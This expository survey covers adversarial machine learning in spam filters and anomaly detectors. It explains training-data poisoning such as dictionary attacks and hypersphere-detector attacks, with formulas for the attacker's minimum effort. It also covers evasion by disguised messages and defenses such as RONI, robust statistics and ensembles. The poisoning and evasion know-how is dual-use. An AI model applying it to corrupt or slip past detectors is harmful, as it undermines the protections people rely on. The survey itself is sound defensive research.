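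Indiscriminate attacks are easier when the attacker will accept any success. If each disguised message has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, a spammer who needs one particular message delivered will probably fail. A spammer with 50 different messages has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, if the chances are independent. In practice they are not, since a filter that catches one disguise will often catch similar ones, but sending more messages still helps. A small change in the filter also matters less to the second spammer, because it may block the one version that used to work while others still get through.

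An indiscriminate attack also requires less knowledge of the victim. In a dictionary attack, the attacker may only need to know which language the victim uses, while a focused attack requires a good guess at the words of a specific future message. But the dictionary attack needs much longer emails.

In his dissertation, Barreno asked whether defenders should choose training data according to whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate. A filter trained on one person's mail might recognize a targeted attack because it differs from what that person normally receives, while a filter trained on everyone's mail would have more examples of an indiscriminate campaign. Barreno tested a detector for email viruses that combined both kinds of data. On nine viruses it performed almost the same as a model that used only the shared data, at least with up to 50 emails from each new user. But the experiment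 did not include targeted attacks, and Barreno considered the question open.

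## How much effort an attack on training requires

The dictionary attack needed only one percent of the training mail to make SpamBayes unusable, but that figure applies to one filter and one attack. A defender would rather know the minimum effort that any attack requires. Theorists proved a limit of this kind for learners in general, and the Berkeley and Tübingen groups later derived more exact limits for one very simple detector.

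### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a model that Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1985. Each time the learner asks for a training example, there is a fixed probability β that an adversary supplies it. The adversary can supply any input at all, has unlimited computing power, and knows the correct classifier, the distribution of genuine inputs and the learner's internal state. The learner must still, with high probability, produce a classifier that errs on less than a share ε of the genuine inputs in each class. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this if

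$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1% of the examples.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose all mail consists of watch advertisements, personal letters, loan offers and newsletters. Watch advertisements are spam and personal letters are legitimate, but the learner has to find out which of the other two is spam. In the first situation, loan offers make up 10% of spam and newsletters make up 10% of legitimate mail. In the second, newsletters make up 10% of spam and loan offers make up 10% of legitimate mail.

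If loan offers are spam and newsletters are legitimate, the attacker adds 10 newsletters labelled spam to every 100 genuine spam messages, and 10 loan offers labelled legitimate to every 100 genuine legitimate ones. If newsletters are spam and loan offers are legitimate, the attacker swaps these labels. Either way, the training set contains 90 watch advertisements, 10 loan offers and 10 newsletters labelled spam, and 90 personal letters, 10 loan offers and 10 newsletters labelled legitimate. The learner can only guess whether loan offers or newsletters are spam, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of each class. The attacker supplied 20 of the 220 messages, or 1/11.

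More data does not raise the limit, because the attacker's share of it stays the same. The limit holds for any algorithm and any amount of computing time. An attacker just below the limit still forces the learner to use many more examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit. If ε is 10%, narrowing the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.1 raises ε/Δ² from 1,000 to 100,000.

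However, the theorem describes the worst case. An attacker above the limit can defeat any learner for some distribution of genuine mail. A particular inbox may contain no types of message as useful to the attacker as the loan offers and newsletters, so the attack may fail there.

A particular learner can be unsafe even when the attacker's share of the training data is below the general limit. The Usenet version of the dictionary attack made SpamBayes misclassify 37% of legitimate mail with 1% of the training messages, far below the limit of 27% for that error rate. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can tolerate any share below ε/4, where ε is the error rate (so 2.5% for an error rate of 10%), if it has enough examples and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them. But finding that classifier can take impractically long, and the proof assumes that one of the candidate classifiers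 is perfectly correct.

Random errors do far less harm than adversarial ones. For some families of classifiers, learners can tolerate any rate of random label flips below one half. Theorists still study adversarial errors. For instance, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares two models of them.

Kearns and Li also found that learners are much more vulnerable if they see examples of only one class. For classifiers that require a particular combination of yes-or-no features, the share of corrupted training examples they can tolerate is then below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the allowed error rate and n is the number of features. With 101 features and an allowed error rate of 10%, that is 0.1%. This suggests that anomaly detectors, which usually learn from normal examples alone, may be especially vulnerable.

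### A detector simple enough to analyze

The Berkeley group came to the problem after Nelson and others built an anomaly detector for email viruses. Nelson later admitted that they never considered that someone might contaminate its training data. In a 2005 master's thesis, Nelson therefore examined how much contamination an attacker would need, replacing the system's learning algorithm with a simpler one that permits an exact answer. Barreno and colleagues included the result in their 2006 paper. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) notes that detectors of this simple kind were also used for intrusion detection.

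The detector treats each input as a point in space. It calculates the mean of its training points and accepts any new point within a fixed distance R of that mean, so the accepted region is a sphere, or a hypersphere if there are more than three features. It retrains regularly, adds every point it has accepted to its training data, and never removes any.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point G outside the sphere, such as a packet that carries an intrusion. In the taxonomy, this is a causative, targeted attack on integrity. Barreno and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the algorithm and its current state, and who supplies all the new data once the attack begins.

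The detector discards any point outside the sphere, and a point well inside it hardly moves the mean. The attacker therefore does best to place points on the edge, where the line from the mean to G crosses it. Retraining moves the mean and the sphere toward G, so the attacker can place the next points closer to G.

### Deriving the attacker's effort

Let Mᵢ be the total number of attack points in the training data after round i. The points added in that round all lie a distance R from the old mean, so the mean moves by R times their share of the data:

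$$\frac{\text{shift in round } i}{R}=\frac{M_i-M_{i-1}}{M_i}=1-\frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

In the simplest version of the model, the original clean data carry no weight. The first attack point then moves the mean by a full radius. Adding up T rounds gives the relative displacement D, the total distance the mean has moved, measured in radii:

$$D=T-\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

If G lies D radii beyond the edge of the original sphere, the attacker needs a displacement of D.

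Sending many points at once increases the displacement in the current round but reduces how much each later point adds. An attacker who sends one point in each of two rounds achieves a displacement of 1.5, while one who sends one point in the first round and nine in the second achieves 1.9. A single point in the third round adds 1/3 in the first case but only 1/11 in the second.

To find the best schedule, multiply all the ratios together. Everything cancels except the first and last terms:

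$$\frac{M_1}{M_2}\cdot\frac{M_2}{M_3}\cdots\frac{M_{T-1}}{M_T}=\frac{M_1}{M_T}=\frac{1}{M}$$

Here M is the total number of attack points, and M₁ is 1 because extra points in the first round add weight without moving the mean any further. The attacker wants the sum of the T − 1 ratios to be as small as possible, but M fixes their product. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are all equal. Each ratio should therefore be M^(−1/(T−1)), which gives

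$$D\le T-(T-1)\,M^{-1/(T-1)}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad M\ge\left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

Suppose G lies 5 radii beyond the edge and the attacker has 10 rounds. The lower bound is 1.8⁹, or about 198 points. The best schedule multiplies the total number of points by 1.8 every round, so the attacker sends almost half of them in the last round. Because points come in whole numbers, the true minimum is slightly higher.

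An attacker who spreads the attack over more rounds needs fewer points. With 20 rounds the bound falls to about 89 points, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches e^(D−1), or about 55. The attacker cannot reach that limit with whole points. Sending one point per round gives a displacement of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which first exceeds 5 in round 83. The attacker therefore needs 83 points over 83 rounds, compared with about 200 over 10. Nelson showed that the problem is equivalent to stacking blocks at the edge of a table so that they extend as far as possible past it.

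Under these assumptions a single point suffices if G is within one radius of the edge, which makes the detector look weaker than it is. Barreno and colleagues therefore also considered a detector that starts with N clean points. There are then T ratios, and their product is N/(N + M). The same argument gives

$$M\ \ge\ N\left[\left(\frac{T}{T-D}\right)^{T}-1\right]\ \ge\ N\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

With 1,000 clean points and a goal 3 radii beyond the sphere's edge, the attacker must add at least 19,100 points, or about 34,400 if there are only 10 rounds. If the defender halves the radius, the same goal lies 7 of the new radii beyond the edge, and the minimum rises to about 1.1 million points. But the smaller sphere also rejects more normal inputs.

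### When the detector forgets old data

The effort grows exponentially only because the detector keeps all its data, so each new point moves the mean less than the one before. But as with the traffic monitor, this makes the detector slow to adapt to real changes, so detectors in practice usually drop old data.

Laskov and Kloft worked out how much security a detector loses by forgetting old data. Their 2009 framework requires the analyst to state formally what the attacker knows and what constrains the attacker, such as a maximum share of the traffic or a maximum false-positive rate, before calculating the optimal attack and its limits. The earlier Berkeley analysis had no such constraints, since it gave the attacker control of all new data.

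In their 2010 technical report *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov explain that they wanted proofs because experiments show what happens on average, while security depends on what could happen. They also doubted that a single analysis could usefully cover all attacks, so they studied specific attacks on specific algorithms, starting with the hypersphere detector.

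Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, confirmed the exponential bound for a detector that keeps all its data. They then considered one that keeps only n points and drops an old one whenever it accepts a new one. If it drops a point at random, an attack point on the edge moves the mean by 1/n of a radius on average, however long the attack has lasted. After i attack points, the expected displacement is

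$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

The effort is now proportional to the distance. The table compares the minimum number of attack points for a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points.

| Distance of the goal beyond the edge, in radii | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Forgetting makes a detector much less secure against attacks with distant goals but barely affects its security against attacks with close ones. The first row matters most in practice, because none of the real attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested lay more than 0.18 radii beyond the edge. Even a detector that forgets nothing offers little protection against such attacks.

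They also tried dropping the stored point closest to the new one. In simulations with 100 stored points, the mean still moved at a steady rate, and faster when there were more features, even though replacing a similar point should slow the attacker. They explain that points in a space with many dimensions are far apart, so even the closest stored point can be a long way from the new one. By their rough estimate, each attack point shifts the mean by n^(−1/d) times as much as under random removal, where n is the number of stored points and d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, that factor is 0.1 in two dimensions and about 0.95 in a hundred.

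### Attackers who control part of the data

The defender's position improves sharply if normal data keep arriving during the attack. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise normal, and that the mean has already moved D radii toward the goal. An attack point moves it 1/n radii further. A normal point lies, on average, at the original center, so it pulls the mean back by D/n. The attack stalls when the two effects balance:

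$$\nu\cdot\frac{1}{n}=(1-\nu)\cdot\frac{D}{n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected displacement never exceeds this value, no matter how many points the attacker sends. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by 0.053 radii, and one who controls 20% can move it by 0.25 radii. Moving it by 3 radii requires 75% of the traffic. Chance can move the mean a little further, but this effect becomes negligible as the window grows.

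Solving for ν shows that the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), which has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit. In both cases, the attacker must supply enough data to cancel the effect of the genuine examples.

The proof assumes that the detector accepts every normal point throughout the attack. In reality, the moving sphere leaves some normal points outside, which removes part of the pull back toward the center. In the technical report, Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard: if the false-positive rate exceeds a threshold α, the operator restores a safe version of the detector and stops retraining for the time being. The ceiling then becomes

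$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

An attacker who controls 15% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.182 radii when the threshold is 0.5%, compared with 0.176 under the simpler assumption.

The researchers tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests to the web server of a German research institute and on 20 types of attack generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. When the attacker supplied all new data and the detector stored 250 requests, every attack succeeded after the attacker had replaced at most 35% of the stored requests. The mean moved only about half as fast as the formula for random removal predicts, partly because they had to approximate the ideal attack points with real requests.

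For an attacker with partial control, they calculated that the share of traffic needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the type of attack. They then simulated one of the most demanding attacks, which was predicted to need 15.2%. It succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. This closely matches the prediction, but they tested only one attack on data from one server. On a busy website, 15% of all requests would take a lot of resources to generate and be hard to hide, but on a site with few visitors it might be only a few dozen requests a day.

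As with the evasion algorithms, an attacker may not be able to send the calculated attack points as real inputs. The researchers built theirs from pieces of normal requests, which made them long and conspicuous, and suggested hiding them in a part of the request that web servers normally ignore. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that, for versions of the detector that first transform the data nonlinearly, this line of work could construct the attack points only in the transformed space, not as real inputs. The bounds therefore tend to understate the attacker's work.

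In the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) keep the detector's radius fixed because an attacker could poison a self-adjusting radius as well. For the false-positive safeguard, the operator has to measure the rate before the poisoned data take effect. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and training on them only after checking how many normal requests the detector would reject.

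## Defenses proposed between 2004 and 2012

Kloft and Laskov studied one simple detector, so they could state exactly how far their safeguard limits an attacker. Six years earlier, Barreno and colleagues had taken a broader approach, with a table that matches defenses to the classes of attack in their taxonomy.

| Attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Regularization, randomization | Regularization, randomization |
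| Causative, indiscriminate | Regularization | Regularization |
| Exploratory, targeted | Information hiding, randomization | Information hiding |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Information hiding | None |

They called this part of their paper speculative and left it to future research to find out whether the defenses work.

Regularization, the penalty on complex models, appears in every causative row of the table. Barreno and colleagues proposed it because it smooths away complexity that an attacker might exploit and lets the designer build in prior knowledge, so the model depends less on the training data. The drawback is that legitimate data also have less influence.

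This drawback can be serious in SpamBayes, whose smoothing constant s is a form of regularization that pulls every word's score toward 0.5. With s = 1, a dictionary attack of 100 emails on a training set of 10,000 raises the score of a word seen once in legitimate mail to 0.985. With s = 100, the score reaches only 0.75, which still counts as evidence of spam. The same change in s lowers the score of a word that has appeared in 20 spam messages and no legitimate ones from 0.98 to 0.58, which is in the range SpamBayes ignores.

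Barreno and colleagues also suggested using a set of known intrusions and their variants to test a learner after each round of training. If the learner suddenly misses many of them, someone may have corrupted its training. Two years later, the Berkeley group applied a similar test to each training message.

### Rejecting harmful training data

The group called this defense Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It is a form of data sanitization, which removes suspect examples before the learner trains on them. The version that Barreno and colleagues tested in 2010 starts with about 1,000 messages the defender already has and selects which new ones to add.

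1. Set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. Train a filter on each training set, then train another on the same set plus the candidate message. Compare how many legitimate and how many spam messages in the quiz the two filters classify correctly, and average the changes over the three pairs.
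4. Repeat step 3 for every calibration message to see how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the candidate if its effect on either kind of mail is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

The small training sets make the test sensitive. Many words in the quiz do not appear in a training set of only 100 messages, so the filter gives them a neutral score of 0.5. With s = 1, training on one dictionary email raises the score of every such word it contains to 0.75, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail.

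In a preliminary experiment by Nelson and colleagues with only 20 training messages, each type of dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8 on a 50-message quiz set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. The larger experiment of 2010 also caught every dictionary email, and each was more than five standard deviations from the median. When the attack used the Usenet word list, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) raised the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from 47% to 95%.

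But the defense now also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam from the training data when there was no attack. If the effects of ordinary messages followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would reject well under 1%. These rejections lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled correctly from 97% to 95%. (The paper's text gives the starting figure as 98%, but its table gives 97%.) The share of spam labelled correctly rose from 80% to 87%, probably because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate.

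RONI is much less effective against the focused attack, catching only 7% to 25% of the attack emails. When the attacker knew all of the target's words, RONI increased the share of targets that reached the inbox from 0% to 21%.

The test also made training about a hundred times slower, though Barreno and colleagues had not optimized it. They warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, since these can resemble legitimate mail more than they resemble old spam. RONI also needs quiz messages with reliable labels. Because it tests each message separately, an attacker could try to spread the damage over many emails that each do too little harm to be rejected.

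Later research on data sanitization found that common methods stop attackers who don't account for them but often fail against attackers who design their poisoned data to evade them. In 2026, developers of large language models still filter their training data, typically by content or source, because retraining a large model to measure the effect of each document would cost far too much.

### Learners that resist bad data

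A defender can also accept that some bad data will get through and make the learner less sensitive to it. Nelson and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2008 against dictionary attacks on a spam filter. These attacks raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, but legitimate mail may still score lower than spam. The filter therefore trained on half of the data and used the scores of the other half to reset its thresholds. It sent no legitimate mail to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount as unsure, but it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set.

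Robust statistics offers a more general approach, studying procedures that still work when a small part of the data comes from an unknown source. Statisticians treat this source as hostile to cover the worst case. Barreno and colleagues recommended two measures from robust statistics to designers of secure learners.

The breakdown point is the share of bad data at which an attacker can push an estimate as far as they like. For a mean, a single bad value is enough. Suppose five temperature sensors report 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees. If an attacker changes the last reading to 1,000, the mean jumps from 20.8 to 216.4, but the median stays at 21. The attacker needs to control half of the data to move the median arbitrarily far.

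The influence function measures how strongly an estimate T reacts to a tiny share ε of bad data at a point x:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(P)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here P is the distribution of the genuine data, and δ_x puts all its weight on x. For the mean, the influence is the distance from x to the mean, and this distance can grow without limit. For the median, the influence is the same for every x above the median. Barreno and colleagues cite work by Christmann and Steinwart which suggests that some common loss functions, combined with regularization, also have bounded influence. This gives the 2006 table some support.

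An attacker can still shift an estimate when influence is bounded. If an attacker supplies 20 of 100 values and makes them all very large, the median lies between the 50th and 51st smallest of the 80 genuine values, instead of between the 40th and 41st. Robust procedures also use clean data less efficiently. When data follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision.

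### Antidote

The Berkeley group built a robust version of the traffic monitor it had poisoned with chaff. The original measures variation by the variance, which squares every deviation from the mean, so a few large bursts of chaff affect it greatly.

The new detector, Antidote, uses the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. This is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For link volumes of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the variance is 2. If the attacker adds chaff that raises the 12 to 40, the variance rises to about 150, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

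Huang and colleagues explain that Antidote finds its directions with an existing algorithm, PCA-Grid, which searches for the directions along which the traffic varies most, as measured by median absolute deviation. Antidote also replaces the alarm threshold with one based on the assumption that the leftover traffic follows a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution.

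Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2009 that poisoning had little effect on Antidote but badly distorted the original detector. Under attack, Antidote balanced missed floods and false alarms much better than the original, and the two performed similarly without poisoning. The robust method suits this problem because the chaff consists of unusual bursts. An attacker could still move the medians by changing the traffic in most of the week's intervals, but would have to send chaff far more often.

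### Combining experts

Barreno and colleagues also considered attackers who may control all the training data. No single learner is guaranteed to be accurate in that case, but a defender who combines several experts, as in the repeated game, can still aim for low regret.

An organization could run one spam filter that retrains every week, one that it never updates, and one that trains only on messages a person has checked. A dictionary attack would ruin the first filter but not the second. The second would fail if legitimate mail gradually changed, while the first would adapt.

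One standard rule gives all experts the same weight at first. After each message, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηc), where c is the cost of that expert's prediction, from 0 to 1, and η sets the speed of adjustment. For the next message, the defender follows one expert, chosen at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. With M experts, K messages and a suitable η, the expected regret is at most

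$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}K\ln M}$$

With 10 experts and 10,000 messages, that is about 107 more errors than the best expert makes. With 100 experts it is about 152, so the 90 extra experts add only about 45 errors. Barreno and colleagues suggested that when an attack succeeds, the defender could add a new expert designed to resist it.

The random choice is essential. If two experts always disagree, an attacker who can predict the combined answer could make it wrong every time, while the better expert would be wrong at most half the time.

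The method has two weaknesses. The defender needs the true label of each message to update the weights, but may not get it for a blocked message because the user may never look at it. Regret also adds up losses over all messages, so a targeted attack that blocks a single bid barely changes it.

### Anticipating the disguise

Against exploratory attacks, the defender can try to predict how spammers will alter their messages. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2004 with an adversary-aware version of naive Bayes. It works out the cheapest disguise for each spam message that the ordinary filter would block, and assumes that the spammer will use it whenever it costs less than delivery is worth. The probability of seeing a message x′ in spam is then the sum over all the originals that the spammer would turn into x′:

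$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here A(x) is the version of x that the spammer sends, which may be x itself. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because ordinary correspondents do not disguise their messages.

Suppose that a pitch's wording is 40 times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail, and that the word "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. An ordinary filter that blocks messages when the odds of spam are above 9 to 1 blocks the pitch. If the spammer adds "meeting", the odds drop to 40 × 2/10, or 8 to 1, and the pitch gets through. The adversary-aware filter is designed on the assumption that every spammer with this pitch will add "meeting". It therefore uses 100% instead of 2% as the share of these pitches that contain the word. The odds become 40 × 100/10, or 400 to 1, and the filter blocks the pitch.

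Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message was penalized ten times as heavily as missing spam.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
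|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a limit on characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter undid nearly all the damage from added words. It also blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter. The example above suggests that it blocked fewer because it is designed for spammers who disguise the pitch, so it classifies the same wording without "meeting" as legitimate.

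One weakness of the method is that it depends on the spammer making the expected changes. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that a spammer who changes nothing can get messages through that the original filter would have caught. The method also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested repeated rounds, in which the spammer adapted to the new filter and the filter adapted again. The adversary-aware filter did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but when spammers could add words, its performance kept swinging between two levels. Once spammers heavily used a word typical of legitimate mail, it became a sign of spam and they dropped it, after which it became typical of legitimate mail again.

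### Spreading the evidence

A defender who cannot predict the disguise can instead avoid relying on a few telltale features. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier to withstand the deletion of any K features from each input. They started from the support vector machine, which chooses weights w so that each training example falls on the correct side of the boundary by a margin. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, their version charges each example

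$$\big[\,1-y\,w\cdot x+s\,\big]_+$$

where s is the total contribution of the K features that help most to classify x correctly, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The classifier therefore has to get the example right even after losing its best evidence.

Suppose one filter gives "watch" a weight of 5 and "buy" and "now" 0.5 each, while another gives all three a weight of 2. A spam message containing all three words scores 6 with either filter. If the spammer removes the word with the highest weight, the score drops to 1 with the first filter and 4 with the second.

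The training problem can still be solved, but it needs roughly one variable for each feature of each example. For 1,000 examples with 1,000 features, that is about a million variables, compared with 2,000 for a standard support vector machine.

Globerson and Roweis tested the classifier on handwritten digits and on two collections of email. With 50 training examples per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels missing, its error rate rose more slowly than that of a standard support vector machine. On a public spam collection, it did better than the support vector machine even when no words were missing. On mail from one researcher's inbox, it did better until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

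These experiments deleted features at random, which is easier to withstand than deletions chosen by an attacker. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using messages that had lost as many features as the test messages, but a real defender would not know that number. The method covers only deletion, so it offers no specific protection against a spammer who adds good words.

Other researchers changed the features. Sculley and colleagues matched fragments of words inexactly, so a filter could still recognize a misspelled word. Wang and colleagues built Anagram, an intrusion detector that examines sequences of typically three to seven bytes, because these are harder for an attacker to imitate than the frequencies of single bytes. It also tests randomly chosen parts of each packet separately, so an attacker has to make every part look normal.

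Ensembles, which combine many classifiers, can also spread the evidence. Huang and colleagues report that Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained spam classifiers on random samples of the messages or random subsets of the words. The ensembles were no more accurate than a single classifier on ordinary mail, but they were much more robust under attack. It was still unknown whether such methods force an attacker to send more queries.

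### Randomness, secrecy and false feedback

Another form of randomization makes the classifier's answers unpredictable. For example, a filter could block a borderline message 60% of the time. This makes probing harder but adds errors on ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues concluded in 2010 that it would help in only a few situations, because the attacker can get the same information with more work. An attacker who sends a hundred copies of a message can estimate its chance of being blocked to within about five percentage points.

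In 2006, the group expected randomization to help mainly against targeted attacks, since a small shift in the boundary can change the result for a single input. Later theoretical work by Vorobeychik and Li, *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, partly supported this. In their models, the best policy was usually to randomize uniformly against targeted attacks and not to randomize at all against indiscriminate ones.

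Information hiding, the 2006 table's main defense against exploratory attacks, means keeping the training data, the features or the classifier's boundary secret. Huang and colleagues urged caution, citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. A filter trained separately for each user is harder to study from outside, but it has less data and learns about new attacks later. If everyone uses the same filter, a spammer can test messages on their own copy.

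The defender can also limit what an attacker learns from each attempt. Email providers can stop sending bounce notices and block remote images, which let a spammer detect that someone has opened the message. Barreno and colleagues considered it impossible to block all such feedback. Without bounce notices, honest senders also don't find out that their messages failed.

Barreno and colleagues also suggested using disinformation. A defender could send false answers to suspected probes, or make it look as if the detector had never learned to recognize a certain intrusion. Attackers who then tried that intrusion would reveal themselves. In effect, the defender poisons the data from which the attacker learns about the detector. But the defender first has to tell probes from ordinary traffic, and Barreno and colleagues expected an arms race over this. They proposed looking for a sudden cluster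 of inputs near the decision boundary, which only a naive attacker would produce.

In 2011, Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet proposed a proven defense against evasion. The simplest of the proposed measures, limiting how many requests each customer can send, is still common in 2026 among companies that sell access to AI models. Such limits make probing slower and more expensive, though an attacker with many accounts can get around them.

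## Testing a classifier by simulated attack before deployment

Most researchers who proposed defenses also tested them against simulated attacks, but they usually built each simulation for one application, one classifier and one attack, so a designer with a different system could not simply reuse it. The Cagliari group wanted a general procedure that any designer could follow before deploying a classifier.

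### Reacting to attackers and anticipating them

A designer can also wait for an attack and then respond to it. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, call this the reactive arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack. The designer studies the attack and changes the system, for example by retraining it or adding features, and then the attacker starts again.

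Image spam appeared around 2005, reached huge volumes in 2006 and 2007, and went through several rounds of attack and defence. Filter makers used character recognition to read the text in the images, and computed signatures of known spam images to block further copies. Spammers added random noise to defeat character recognition, which also gave each copy a different signature. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, find it ironic that this noise resembled the noise in CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features, which could quickly tell spam images from photographs and charts.

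Image spam later declined, but Roli and colleagues consider the cause debatable. The classifiers may have deterred spammers, or the images may have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), spammers could have gone on to imitate the colors and detail of legitimate pictures, but this would have made the files even larger.

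In the proactive arms race, the designer plays both sides before deployment:

1. Model the attacker.
2. Simulate the attack.
3. Measure its effect.
4. If the effect is serious, develop a countermeasure and repeat the process with the changed system.

A designer who planned to rely on character recognition, for instance, could have added noise to sample images and seen the software fail. Roli and colleagues expect this approach to delay each step of the reactive race, since attackers need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness that the designer has missed. They recommend using it alongside reactive defences.

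### A case for reacting

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that reactive defense, which security experts often dismiss as chasing the latest bug, can do nearly as well as proactive defense under certain conditions. The paper models a company's computer system as a graph in which each edge is a step an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges, and the more an edge receives, the more it costs the attacker to use it.

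The reactive defender knows nothing about the system's weak points at first. After each attack, the defender sees which edges the attacker used and shifts some of the budget to them, taking all past attacks into account. Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed allocation chosen with complete knowledge of the system. If there are ten edges, and each unit of budget on an edge costs the attacker one unit, their bound on the difference is about 14% of the budget per attack after 100 attacks and below 4% after 1,000.

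A reactive defender also doesn't have to guess what attackers want. If an attacker values only one of ten equally exposed targets, a proactive defender who doesn't know which one can only divide the budget equally among them. The attacker's return is then ten times as high as if the whole budget protected that target.

Barth and colleagues' result on reactive defense requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget without loss, and that the defender can observe past attacks. They had company security spending in mind, but the conditions also matter for classifiers. A bidder who loses a contract because of a focused attack on a spam filter may get no second chance and may never learn of the attack. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive defense is unsuitable when the defender has no later round in which to use what it has learned.

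### What the usual tests leave out

Cross-validation cannot measure security, because the data it reuses do not show what attackers will do later. Ordinary changes in the data also call for a different test, but that test measures how quickly the classifier recovers, whereas a designer preparing for attacks needs to know before deployment which ones to guard against. Biggio and colleagues therefore proposed a what-if analysis, in which the designer makes an assumption about the attacker, generates the data that would result and measures the classifier's performance on them.

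Simulating an attack requires definite assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and capability, which the three axes of the Berkeley taxonomy do not specify precisely enough. For example, a dictionary attack that uses every possible word belongs to the same class as one that uses the Aspell dictionary, although the first did far more damage to SpamBayes. The difference comes from how well the attacker knows the victim's vocabulary and how long an email they can send. Barreno and colleagues discussed such assumptions only briefly alongside the axes in 2010, and Huang and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2011.

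### What an attacker can change

Huang and colleagues distinguish two models of how an attacker corrupts data. In the insertion model, the attacker completely controls a small number of data points. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all data points, but only to a limited degree.

Insertion fits the attacks on SpamBayes because a spammer can write almost any message but can get only a limited number into the training set, so effort is naturally measured by the number of messages. Alteration fits the traffic monitor, where the attacker can only add chaff to other people's traffic and effort is measured by the amount added.

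The application also limits what an attacker can do. A spammer controls the text of an email but not its exact route or time of arrival, and mail servers add information to it on the way. In the study of the traffic monitor, the group ruled out falsified traffic reports because the attacker wanted to stay hidden until the flood.

Huang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not alter benign examples, because outsiders can usually create only malicious ones. They left attacks by insiders, who might be able to alter benign ones, for future research.

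### What an attacker can know

Huang and colleagues distinguish between the attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features and of the data. They apply Kerckhoffs's principle to all three, because a system that depends on a secret is exposed once the secret leaks.

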